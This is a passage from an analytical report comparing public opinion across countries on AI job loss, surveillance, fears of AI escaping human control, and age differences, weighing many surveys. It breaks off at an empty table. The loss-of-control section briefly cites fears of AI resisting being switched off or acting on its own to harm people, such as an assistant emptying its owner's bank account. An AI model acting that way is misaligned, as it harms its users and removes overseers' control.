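The gap also seems to vary by country. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (June 2026) reported that about half of adults with internet access in China and the United States agreed that AI might replace their jobs, compared with two-thirds in South Korea and India. The word "might" makes this statement easier to agree with than Ipsos's question, which probably explains some of the higher numbers. But the South Korean and Indian shares were about as large as the shares of Ipsos respondents there who expected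 heavy national job losses (65% and 62%), while in the United States the personal figure was about 20 points lower than the national one.

An older poll also put South Korea near the top. *Public Perception of AI* (Seth, 2024) reported a survey of 1,000 adults in each of ten countries, which the polling firm Morning Consult conducted for the manufacturer 3M between December 2023 and January 2024. On average, 48% worried that AI would replace them at work. Worry was highest in Mexico, South Korea, China and Brazil, close to average in Japan (47%), and below average in Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. People in the four most worried countries were also the most likely to call AI a tool for solving problems, so fear for one's job did not imply hostility to the technology.

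The 2026 data clearly support only South Korea's position. China was level with the United States in S&P Global's survey, which didn't cover Mexico or Brazil. In the Ipsos poll, Mexico (66%) was about average on national job losses and Brazil (61%) was below average, after falling seven points in a year. The Ipsos poll doesn't directly test 3M's findings, because 3M asked people about their own jobs.

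### Has the fear grown?

In Ipsos's surveys, the average share of people expecting job losses rose from 64% in late 2024 to 67% in late 2025. The share rose by nine points in Britain, Poland and Singapore. It fell by nine points in Indonesia, which still tied for first place, so the ranking would have looked different a year earlier.

In the European Union, fear of job loss from AI fell slightly over the longer term up to 2024. When Verian surveyed EU citizens for the European Commission in April and May 2024, 66% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created (*Artificial intelligence and the future of work*). Five years earlier, 72% had feared job losses from AI and robots, according to Euronews (2025).

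Fear of job loss appears to have changed far more in Latin America, with a peak in 2018, but this may partly reflect changes in the survey question. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed answers from 48,403 people in 16 countries to four rounds of Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey. Latinobarómetro changed its question every time, and only the 2017 version mentioned AI as well as robots. The researchers also sorted respondents into four profiles by background, economic outlook and political attitudes. The last column shows the lowest and highest agreement among those profiles.

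| Year | Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI and robots will eliminate more jobs than they create | 74–79% |
| 2018 | Robots will take my job or a family member's | 83–85% |
| 2020 | Robots will take away my workplace within ten years | 42–48% |
| 2023 | Robots will take my job in ten years' time | 45–49% |

Cremaschi and colleagues acknowledge that including family members probably inflated the 2018 figure. That peak looks even less reliable because no respondent strongly disagreed in 2018, whereas more than 12% did in 2020 and in 2023. Opinion alone seems unlikely to produce a zero among thousands of people, so Latinobarómetro may have offered or recorded the answers differently that year. The drop after 2017 could also reflect a change in the question, which first asked about the whole job market and then about the respondent's own job. The 2020 and 2023 questions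 are the most alike, and fear rose slightly between those years.

A person's country predicted their fear of job loss better than their social group did. Cremaschi and colleagues calculated mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one fact about people helps to predict another. In every round, country was at least six times as informative about fear of job loss as education, which was one of the stronger social predictors. Brazil had unusually many people at both extremes. In Venezuela and Paraguay, fear started high and fell noticeably in 2020.

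The four profiles differed by only a few points. People who distrusted institutions and expected the economy to get worse were the most fearful in 2018 and 2020, but in 2020 they were six points above the group with the most trust and optimism. In 2017, they were slightly less likely than the others to agree that AI and robots would eliminate jobs overall.

Cremaschi and colleagues conclude that less educated people feared job loss most, that residents of large cities feared it less, and that people on the left feared it more in 2017 and 2018, but that this difference had faded or reversed by 2023. However, their methods section defines a positive coefficient as more fear, while in the results section they interpret a negative one that way. If the methods section is right, less educated people were less fearful in 2017, 2020 and 2023. The 2018 results lean towards that reading, because dissatisfaction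 with democracy and pessimism about one's own finances both had positive coefficients that year, and both were most common in the most fearful profile. This is only a rough check, because the profiles differ in many other ways.

### When job loss becomes a catastrophe

These figures don't measure how many people expect a catastrophe, because someone who expects fewer jobs may be picturing a few years of higher unemployment followed by recovery. Few surveys include questions about whether the losses would last or lead to disorder, and the international ones mostly cover only whether jobs will disappear.

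King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) draws on a survey of 2,000 UK adults that the polling firm Opinium conducted in April 2026.

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Worried that AI will replace their own job (workers only) | 38% |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment | 57% |
| If widespread job losses come, they will be worse than a normal recession | 50% |
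| AI will eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest | 22% |

The third statement comes closest to describing a lasting collapse in employment. The reason given was that AI would keep improving and take more jobs before workers could recover. But respondents were judging what would follow if widespread losses happened, so some of the 50% may consider those losses unlikely. The 22% who expect unrest are the clearest evidence that some people expect a catastrophe, and they make up at most two in five of those who expect widespread unemployment. Even their answer could refer to a few months of riots that wouldn't bring down the social order.

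The evidence for other countries is only indirect. In the same poll as its questions about AI, Ipsos asked whether large-scale protests or riots over how the country was run were likely in 2026. Only 21% of Singaporeans, who tied for first in expecting AI to eliminate many jobs, thought such unrest was likely, the lowest share in the 30 countries. In Indonesia, 69% expected unrest, but 80% also expected to have more disposable income in 2026, compared with only 27% in France. Large majorities in both countries expected AI to eliminate many jobs, but most Indonesians evidently thought they could still become better off that year.

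## In which countries does surveillance stand out as a fear?

Among the countries that researchers have compared directly, people in Germany are the most uneasy about AI surveillance and people in China the least. Anthropic's interviews show a similar gap, with 17% of Western Europeans and 7% of East Asians raising surveillance or privacy, but few of the East Asian interviewees are likely to have lived in mainland China. Most of them probably lived in democracies, since Japan and South Korea are among the five countries with the largest shares of Claude use, according to Anthropic's usage data. Most studies with other designs instead compare the West with China.

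It is also hard to tell from the interviews whether people fear surveillance by governments or by companies, because Anthropic counted the two together. Its quoted example is a worker from the Netherlands who feared AI built mostly for "ads, spying, and bland output".

### Germany and China, statement by statement

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from creating jobs to destroying humanity. Each participant saw a random 15 and rated how likely each one was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall (its "value"). The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale from -100 to +100.

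In the table, the first number in each pair is the Chinese average and the second is the German one.

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervises our private life | 63 / 58 | 40 / 73 | -37 / -18 | -25 / -64 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 64 / 56 | 23 / 28 | 41 / 22 | 3 / -28 |
| knows my secrets | 31 / 67 | 3 / 67 | 9 / -87 | 17 / -100 |
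| knows everything about me | 20 / -5 | 17 / 52 | 17 / -33 | -7 / -33 |
| controls what messages we receive | 39 / 8 | 36 / 44 | -14 / -33 | -18 / -50 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | -37 / 0 | 7 / 70 | -13 / -56 | -4 / -67 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 12 / 22 | 4 / 18 | 22 / 7 | 20 / -12 |

Chinese and German participants both expected AI to watch people. The Chinese participants rated supervision of public behaviour the second most likely of all 71 statements. Both groups saw some use in it, but the Chinese felt roughly neutral about it overall, while the Germans disliked it. Both groups placed supervision of private life among their three greatest risks, and the Chinese saw even less benefit in it than the Germans did.

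The Germans felt worse than the Chinese about AI in general, so their dislike of surveillance may not be a specific fear. Their value scores were 32 points lower on average, both across all 71 statements and across the three about supervision or AI knowing everything. On risk, however, the gap was 24 points for those three statements, compared with 15 overall, which is some sign that the Germans worried about surveillance in particular.

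"Knows my secrets" is the obvious exception, because every German who rated it gave it the lowest possible value score. But only about a dozen people in each country rated each statement, so one person moving from one end of the scale to the other would shift an average by about 17 points. The German value score for "Knows everything about me", which means nearly the same thing, was 67 points higher.

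Brauner and colleagues recruited through personal networks, and most participants were young and had degrees. Women made up about two-thirds of the Chinese group and 40% of the German one. The researchers grouped people by country of origin, so some of the Chinese participants may have been living in Germany. They advise caution about individual statements and trust the overall averages more.

They also estimated how each group combined risk and benefit into an overall judgement. Leaving out a small interaction term, the results are:

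- German value = -10 - 0.34 × risk + 0.72 × benefit
- Chinese value = 10 - 0.46 × risk + 0.48 × benefit

Ten extra points of benefit raised a statement's value for the Germans by about seven points, while ten extra points of risk lowered it by only about three. The Chinese gave risk and benefit almost equal weight. The Germans saw more risk in AI but gave it less weight, which doesn't fit the idea that they judge AI mainly by its dangers.

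For supervision of private life, the formulas predict a value of -48 in Germany and -26 in China. Perceived risk lowers the German value by 25 points and the Chinese value by 19, while perceived lack of benefit lowers them by 13 and 18. These differences almost cancel out, so nearly all of the predicted gap comes from the starting points (-10 in Germany and +10 in China), which reflect something other than perceived risk and benefit. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in the Chinese government might be part of the explanation, though they didn't measure it. A general tendency among Chinese respondents to give more favorable scores would have the same effect.

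### Facial recognition in four countries

A much larger study, *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021), points the same way. The researchers surveyed 6,633 people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in August and September 2019. They recruited people through mobile apps and websites with small rewards, and used quotas and weights to match each country's internet users. The results below exclude the 8% who had never heard of facial recognition.

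| View | China | UK | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept facial recognition in general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Oppose it in general | 9% | 22% | 25% | 31% |
| Accept its private use | 71% | 50% | 52% | 33% |
| Accept its use by government | 51% | 42% | 37% | 38% |
| Accept central government as provider | 60% | 47% | 35% | 37% |
| Accept private companies as provider | 17% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
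| Support government surveillance in general | 52% | 47% | 38% | 40% |

Germany stands out for its wariness of facial recognition in general and of private uses, such as unlocking one's own phone. Germans and Americans are equally wary of government use.

The gap between China and the West also appears in *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which 601 people in China, Europe and the United States rated three traffic-camera systems. In the first, human operators watched the footage. In the second, AI detected violations and identified people. The third also displayed offenders' faces, names and identity details on roadside screens. People in all three regions preferred the human operators and liked the public shaming least, but Chinese respondents accepted both AI systems significantly more than Europeans or Americans did. Wang and colleagues adjusted for age and gender,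 but they too relied partly on participants to pass the survey on.

None of this directly measures fear of a catastrophe. Someone can accept traffic cameras and still dread a government that tracks every citizen, or object to face scans in shops while expecting nothing worse than unwanted adverts.

### Who is doing the watching?

Only 17% of Chinese and 15% of German respondents accepted private companies as providers of facial recognition, while 60% of Chinese and 37% of Germans accepted the state. Americans made little distinction between companies and the state. More than half of Germans accepted partnerships between government and business, perhaps because they hoped that each partner would restrain the other. Kostka and colleagues suspect that people don't understand how such systems work, since almost all state surveillance technology involves a private company.

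Surveys in China found plenty of opposition to commercial uses of facial recognition. iTnews Asia's *China residents against use of facial recognition tech* reports the results of a Beijing News think tank's survey of 1,515 residents. About 87% opposed the technology in commercial zones and 69% opposed it for entry to residential areas, while 43% to 52% disapproved of it in places like hospitals, schools and offices. Just over half felt forced to use it. Borak, in *Facial recognition is used in China for everything from refuse collection*, writes that data leaks were among the main concerns and notes that Beijing News is a state media outlet.

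Some Chinese respondents also worry about being tracked. In a late-2019 survey of about 6,000 people by the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Centre, 57% were concerned about someone tracking their movements, and 74% preferred other means of identification to facial recognition, Fortune (2020) reported. A few months earlier, Kostka and colleagues had found 67% acceptance of the technology. Both results can be true if people tolerate facial recognition but would choose an alternative if they could. The tracking question also didn't specify who was doing the tracking, which may have made it easier to answer yes. Respondents to the Nandu survey also worried about leaks caused by poor security, according to the news site Sixth Tone. Brauner's Chinese participants had a similar concern, and everyone who rated misuse of AI by criminals gave it the highest possible risk score.

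There is less evidence on India, Japan and South Korea, and most of it concerns regulation or privacy in general. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries about who should have authority over AI. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government to technology firms, while Indians showed no clear preference and Brazilians slightly preferred letting firms regulate themselves. Across the seven countries, people favoured government authority in policing but had no clear preference in the workplace. People who want the government to regulate AI don't necessarily trust it to use AI for surveillance, since they may want strict laws because they fear the police.

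Pew Research Center's 2025 survey included all three Asian countries, but its question about government measured trust to regulate AI, not fear of surveillance. In Kelley and colleagues' 2019 survey, at least half of South Koreans expected AI to reduce privacy, which fits poorly with the idea that East Asians are unconcerned about it. They may expect to lose privacy without considering it a major danger, or they may not think of it when a chatbot asks what worries them.

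### What people may not tell a survey

The most serious objection to the Chinese figures is that people under authoritarian rule may hide their fear of the state, which researchers call preference falsification. The problem is worse when the topic is surveillance, because the people who most fear government monitoring have the most reason to suspect that the government is monitoring the survey. Kostka and colleagues acknowledge that some cautious respondents may have given false answers, even though the survey was anonymous.

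A list experiment can estimate how much people are hiding. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. One group receives three harmless statements, and the other receives the same three plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their view of the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

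List experiments in China in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each time, found much less support for the government when people were asked indirectly. Asked directly, around 94% of respondents supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but the list experiments put his support at 65% to 70%. Between 85% and 89% said directly that China's system of government was best, compared with just over 50% by the indirect method. Only 8% of people who said they wouldn't protest against the government gave fear as the reason, but the list experiments suggested that fear kept about 40% of all respondents from protesting.

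Other list experiments in China have found less concealment, from none to about 14 points, and still show that most people trust the central government. Across 21 studies in authoritarian countries, people overstated their support for the regime by an average of 14 points.

How China compares with the other countries on facial recognition depends heavily on how honestly Chinese respondents answered. If they overstated their acceptance of government use by 14 points, the true figure would be 37%, about the same as in Germany and the United States. If they overstated it by 25 points, close to the average in the 2020 experiments, China would be the least accepting of the four countries.

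But those experiments asked about the party and its leaders, and answering a question about cameras is probably less dangerous. 51% of Chinese respondents told Kostka and colleagues that they accepted government use of facial recognition, compared with the 94% who openly supported Xi. If people had felt similar pressure to approve of both, the figures should have been closer.

Neutral answers offer another rough check. In *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*, Kostka (2023) reanalysed the facial recognition survey along with surveys on two other technologies. She also counted neutral respondents as doubters, because she suspected that some Chinese respondents had chosen "neither accept nor oppose" to conceal their doubts.

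| Facial recognition | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Openly opposed | 9% | 32% |
| Opposed or neutral | 34% | 63% |

Opposition to facial recognition would be about equal in China (34%) and Germany (32%) if every neutral answer in China concealed opposition and every neutral answer in Germany was sincere. That assumption is extreme, and frightened respondents could also have claimed to accept the technology. But hidden opposition among neutral respondents could explain the gap in open opposition even if everyone who claimed to accept facial recognition was sincere.

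Fear of the Chinese government can't explain why few East Asian users mentioned surveillance in Anthropic's interviews. Japanese and South Korean users rarely mentioned it, even though they had much less reason to fear punishment for criticising the state.

### Monitoring as protection

Chinese acceptance of surveillance may also be sincere, especially among people who think it protects them. In the four-country survey, 68% of Chinese respondents associated facial recognition with more benefits than risks, compared with 51% to 54% elsewhere. In every country, people who thought it improved security were more likely to accept it. According to Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society's acceptance of biometric surveillance*, a follow-up by the same research group found that fear of terrorism influenced attitudes more in the United States than in some of the other countries, so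 Chinese people aren't alone in giving up privacy for safety.

Germans who expected facial recognition to increase surveillance were more likely to accept the technology, while Chinese respondents who expected the same were less likely to. Kostka suggests that some people associate surveillance with public security. If so, researchers can't safely assume that everyone who expects more surveillance fears it.

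Digital surveillance may also seem less offensive than surveillance in person. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, gave college students in two regions of China different information about surveillance operations. Digital surveillance was less likely than surveillance in person to damage their trust in other people. Xu argues that this is because no person intrudes on their private lives. Students in every group had similar reasons to be careful about criticising the state, so self-censorship is a less convincing explanation for the difference. But the experiment compares only two kinds of surveillance, so it doesn't show that the students welcome the digital kind.

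*Fear of nothing to hide?* (Fan and Wu, 2024) combined a national Chinese survey with data on where the government had installed facial recognition cameras. The cameras did not increase people's concern about the privacy of their information. People may have sincerely accepted the cameras, or those near them may have been more careful about what they told researchers.

Kostka's comparison of technologies gives some support to the protection argument. Only 2% of Chinese respondents openly opposed the government's COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, while 9% opposed facial recognition. She suggests that the apps' health benefits made people more accepting, although the surveys took place in different years. Chinese citizens have also resisted monitoring that had no such justification. When the city of Suzhou promoted an app-based "civility code" for residents in 2020, the public reaction was so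 hostile that officials dropped it within days.

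## Where do people expect AI to escape human control?

In 2026 the London research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and many of them described a future in which AI "takes control". Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns, along with job losses and misuse, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. This fear differs from fear of surveillance, which assumes that a person or institution is still directing the AI. Canadians, Australians and Brazilians had written about machines taking over as early as 2019, but most of the detailed figures on this fear come from the United States and Britain.

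Just over a third of Public First's respondents placed the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration, energy security or geopolitical rivalry. GZERO Media compares the countries by whether people expect AI to make society better or worse. The United States and Canada had the most negative balance, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The survey averaged about 1,200 people per country, which is enough to distinguish the United States from Nigeria, but probably not France from Britain.

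This ranking measures general optimism, not how many people expect a takeover.

The phrase "takes control" is also vague. It could mean a machine that resists being switched off, or software that decides who gets a loan, with no way to appeal. Only 6.7% of Anthropic's interviewees raised existential risk, so some of Public First's respondents may have had the milder meaning in mind.

### What American pessimism consists of

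Public First asked people whether AI would make things better or worse for themselves, for society and for the next generation. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), a Politico article, gives three years of American answers about society. The last two columns are derived from the first two.

| Year | Better for society | Worse for society | Neither answer | Balance (points) |
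|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 39% | 34% | 27% | +5 |
| 2025 | 40% | 36% | 24% | +4 |
| 2026 | 31% | 40% | 29% | -9 |

Between 2025 and 2026, the share of optimists fell by nine points and the share of pessimists rose by four, so the balance fell by 13 points. Some people may have moved directly from optimism to pessimism. Americans were still positive on balance about AI's effect on their own lives, by 5 points, down from 15 in 2024.

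The United States was one of the two most pessimistic countries in the survey, but Americans worried most about misinformation, deepfakes (realistic faked images, audio or video) and job loss. Dahlkamp also reports growing worry about the resources that AI consumes. If loss of control ranked high across all 15 countries, it must either have come close behind Americans' top concerns or have ranked higher in other countries. Americans' pessimism about AI is therefore poor evidence that they expect a takeover more than Nigerians or Indians do.

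### American and British polls in September 2026

Public First polled Americans again on 13–15 September 2026, this time for Politico, asking 2,064 adults online how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the shares who saw at least a moderate risk, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) gives the share who saw little or none.

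| Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | US adults |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |
| Very small or none | 22% |
| Remainder | 15% |

The first three rows add up to 63%, which news reports rounded to two-thirds. "Terrified" seems too strong a word for all of these respondents. Someone who sees a one-in-twenty chance of AI killing everyone might reasonably call the risk moderate or even significant, given the stakes. Only "almost certain" clearly expresses an expectation, and "eventually" sets no deadline, so even respondents who chose that answer could have been thinking of the next century.

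The share of Americans who expect AI to destroy humanity is therefore uncertain, but 17% to 37% is a sensible range, depending on how one reads "significant". In Jain's poll of registered voters, 27% called extinction by AI likely.

Politico's question specifies an outcome but no cause, so its figures may include people who expect misuse rather than loss of control.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans in its September poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is much closer to loss of control, because the AI does the harm itself. But the harm could fall far short of a catastrophe, as when an AI assistant empties its owner's bank account. People who expect a loss-of-control catastrophe probably have reason to say yes to both pollsters, but so do people who expect small accidents from AI and a large disaster from terrorists.

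In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising concern in September after a week of warnings about the technology. An earlier YouGov survey, from December 2025, found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. It also found that 72% would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval, and only 18% trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions. Most Britons therefore want to keep control of AI in everyday matters too, though they can want this without expecting a disaster.

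The table sets these polls beside the September poll by Quinnipiac University.

| Poll | Country | Subject of the question | Result | Specifies AI acting on its own? | Specifies harm to humanity as a whole? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | United States | Size of the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate | No | Yes |
| CBS News, September 2026 | United States | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried | Yes | No |
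| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | United States | Concern about a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned | No | Yes |
| YouGov, December 2025 | Britain | Concern that AI could pose a threat to humanity | 75% concerned | No | Yes |

The Quinnipiac and YouGov results are the most comparable across the Atlantic because both polls measured concern about a threat to humanity. About three-quarters of people in each country expressed this concern. The two-point difference is not meaningful, since the wording and dates differ. Politico's 63% measures something different. It counts people who rated a risk as moderate or higher, and people can be concerned about a risk they consider small.

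YouGov's older British and American polls on the causes of extinction are more alike in format, though they were run at different times. About equal shares of Britons (17%) and Americans (16%) picked robots or AI. These polls give no evidence that the two publics differ much in how seriously they take extinction by AI.

The September figures may also be unusually high. Landymore writes that shortly before the Politico poll, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to slow development together, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed. About half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, five headlines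 slightly raised belief in existential threats. A week of front-page warnings could plausibly raise it more, and some of the effect may have worn off since.

### How an optimistic country can fear a takeover

Positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup had polled, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, September 2026). Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), notes high levels of worry in Western countries. These findings about general feelings don't show how many people outside the West expect AI to escape human control.

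A country that is more pessimistic about AI doesn't necessarily have more people who expect it to take over, partly because pessimists can have other worries. Suppose 60% of people in one country expect AI to improve society and 25% expect it to make society worse. If four in five of those pessimists expected a takeover, they would be 20% of the population. Suppose a second country matches the American figures for 2026, with 31% expecting improvement and 40% expecting harm. If only three in eight of its pessimists expected a takeover and the rest worried about jobs or deepfakes, those expecting a takeover would be 15% of the population.

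The calculation also assumes that only pessimists fear a takeover, which is probably wrong. Someone who thinks AI will most likely cure diseases and raise incomes, but sees a one-in-ten chance that people lose control of it, can truthfully answer that AI will make society better. More than 90% of Public First's respondents believed AI would transform the world, according to Chen (2026), in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*. People can also imagine losing control of a technology that powerful.

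Many people are both excited and nervous about AI. *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (Social Science Research Council, 2026) reports that the two feelings were almost equally common in Ipsos's survey of 32 countries, and increasingly felt by the same people. Stanford HAI reports that 59% of people see more benefits than drawbacks in AI and 52% are nervous about it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 11% must have given both answers, and the true overlap is probably much larger. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* similarly found that many individuals see AI's uses and worry about its dangers, so the public does not divide into supporters and opponents.

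In the Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% said that AI was good enough already and that development should pause. At least 15% therefore saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Similarly, most respondents in the 15-country survey who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

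People in poorer countries seem to be optimistic about AI more because they expect to gain from it than because they don't fear it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* describes views of AI's risks as similar across countries, but people in emerging economies more often think the benefits outweigh the risks. Ipsos found the same pattern when it asked about employment, as countries differed far more on whether AI would create jobs than on whether it would destroy them.

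Loss of control could be an exception. People in emerging economies are also more confident that companies will develop AI in the public interest, and more likely to consider existing safeguards adequate. Stanford HAI reports that Southeast Asians have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI. People who believe that governments and companies have AI under control have less reason to expect it to escape. In Anthropic's interviews, the concerns of people in poorer regions also tended to be less about existential risk. People in these countries quite possibly fear an AI takeover less, but the optimism rankings alone can't establish that.

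Those rankings are a poor guide to how much people fear AI. Public First ranked Brazil fourth for optimism about AI's effect on society. Yet in Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 48% of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, almost as many as in the United States and Italy (50% each), according to New Space Economy's *What Does the World Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In India, which was just behind Vietnam in Public First's ranking, the figure was 19%. Brazilians may expect AI to benefit their society and still feel uneasy about it. The surveys were also a year apart and may have reached different kinds of Brazilians.

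Pew Research Center's results generally look gloomier than Gallup's, since excitement was not the most common answer in any of the 25 countries. But Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and in 15 countries that was the most common answer. Someone with mixed feelings who leans slightly towards hope could count as positive in Gallup's survey and as undecided in Pew's.

### China and other gaps in the data

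Comparing fear of an AI takeover across many countries requires asking people in each the same question, which pollsters have seldom done. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* is a database of 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries, grouped by similar meaning. As of August 2025, the group on concern about extinction had three questions from one country, with average agreement of 54%. The group on the perceived risk of extinction had five questions from two countries, with average agreement of 28%. With so few questions, the gap may be due to wording as much as anything else, but it is still a reason not to compare one country's worry with another's estimate of risk.

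Public First's September question would be worth asking in more countries. The firm asked only Americans, three months after it had polled people in 14 other countries about AI's effect on society.

China is the most important country missing from the 15-country survey. Public First asked people elsewhere whether they trusted Chinese AI but, as Chen notes, did not poll there. Anthropic's interviews are no substitute because the company doesn't officially offer Claude in China.

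Brauner and colleagues' small comparison of Chinese and German participants included a direct statement about humans no longer being able to control AI. Both groups considered it less likely than the average statement in the study, the Chinese by 49 points and the Germans by 22. They differed more on its risk, which the Germans rated 52 points above their average for all statements and the Chinese only 3 points above theirs. Because each risk rating is compared with the group's own average, this gap reflects different concerns and not just more worry among the Germans overall.

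Each country had only about a dozen ratings, though, so about two participants switching from one end of the scale to the other would have closed the gap in likelihood, and about three would have closed the gap in risk.

GlobeScan's poll offers some support of a different kind, since young people in China were about a third as likely as young Americans to consider AI's dangers very serious. Chinese respondents may hold back criticism of the state, but that is a weaker objection here than it was for surveillance, because saying that a machine might escape control doesn't accuse the government of anything. The government does promote AI as a national priority, though. Young people in Japan, who have no comparable reason for caution, gave almost the same answer.

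But GlobeScan asked about danger in general, so its figures can't show whether young Chinese and Japanese people expect AI to stay under control or simply expect less harm of every kind. They also can't show what young Indians, who were as worried as young Americans, had in mind. Some may be picturing a takeover, while others may be thinking of lost jobs or faked videos.

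## Do younger and older people imagine different dangers?

In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 60% of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The gap was almost the same, 62% to 29%, when YouGov asked about human extinction in general. The younger respondents were more worried about extinction, and AI was one of several ways they thought it might happen.

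### Extinction fears in 2023

The age gap for AI was about as large as the gaps for climate change, an asteroid impact, an alien invasion, an act of God and a global inability to have children. Young people have no special reason to fear asteroids, so most of the gap must have a more general cause than a particular fear of AI.

Young people worried more than older people about nearly everything except war. Young and old were equally concerned about nuclear weapons and world war, each of which worried roughly two-thirds of Americans. As a result, people over 65 were about twice as likely to worry about nuclear weapons as about AI, while people under 30 worried about the two almost equally.

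Part of the gap came from beliefs about timing. Among people under 30, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of those 65 and over, and the difference narrowed over longer periods. The gap also appeared for alien invasion, which suggests that careless answers may have contributed. But people who click at random should choose "concerned" only about half the time, so carelessness alone can't explain a figure of 60%.

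Familiarity with AI may also have mattered. Among frequent users of AI tools, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were equally worried about nuclear weapons. Young people use AI more, so the age gap and the usage gap probably overlap.

### Young Americans catch up

Older Americans used to worry more than younger ones about AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the share of each age group that felt more concerned than excited about it. The latest figures come from a probability sample of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026.

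| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Oldest minus youngest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 12 |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 16 |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 19 |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 20 |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 9 |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 4 |

In 2023, older Americans were half as likely as young ones to worry about AI ending humanity, but much more likely to feel mostly concerned about AI in daily life. Both can be true because Pew asked people to weigh their concern against their excitement, and young people could fear extinction but still like the technology. That year, 17% of people under 30 were more excited than concerned, compared with 4% of those 65 and over.

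Since 2024, the share of under-30s who feel mostly concerned about AI has risen by 16 points, and the share who feel mostly excited has fallen from 19% to 11%. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell by 12 points between 2023 and 2026. That fall accounts for nearly half of the relative change in concern between the two groups.

Fear of job loss has grown fastest among the young. The next table shows the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years.

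| Age | 2024 | 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 |
| 65+ | 58% | 63% | +5 |

Adults under 30 are now about as likely as the middle-aged to expect AI to reduce jobs. A telephone survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll in March 2026 found larger differences between generations. In that survey, 81% of Gen Z (born 1997 to 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 71% of Millennials, 66% of Baby Boomers and 57% of the Silent Generation (born before 1946). But CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect fewer jobs, and suggested that familiarity with AI might explain this. The CBS poll used an online panel and different wording. In two of the three polls, the oldest Americans were the least likely to expect job losses, but the size of the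 difference is uncertain.

Gallup (2026) found a similar shift in general opinion of AI. The share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level (40%). Views worsened most among young adults.

### Thirteen areas of life

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed American comparison by age. The centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, nearly all of them the same people. It asked whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. The table shows the share who expected a negative impact.

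| Area | Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Youngest minus oldest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
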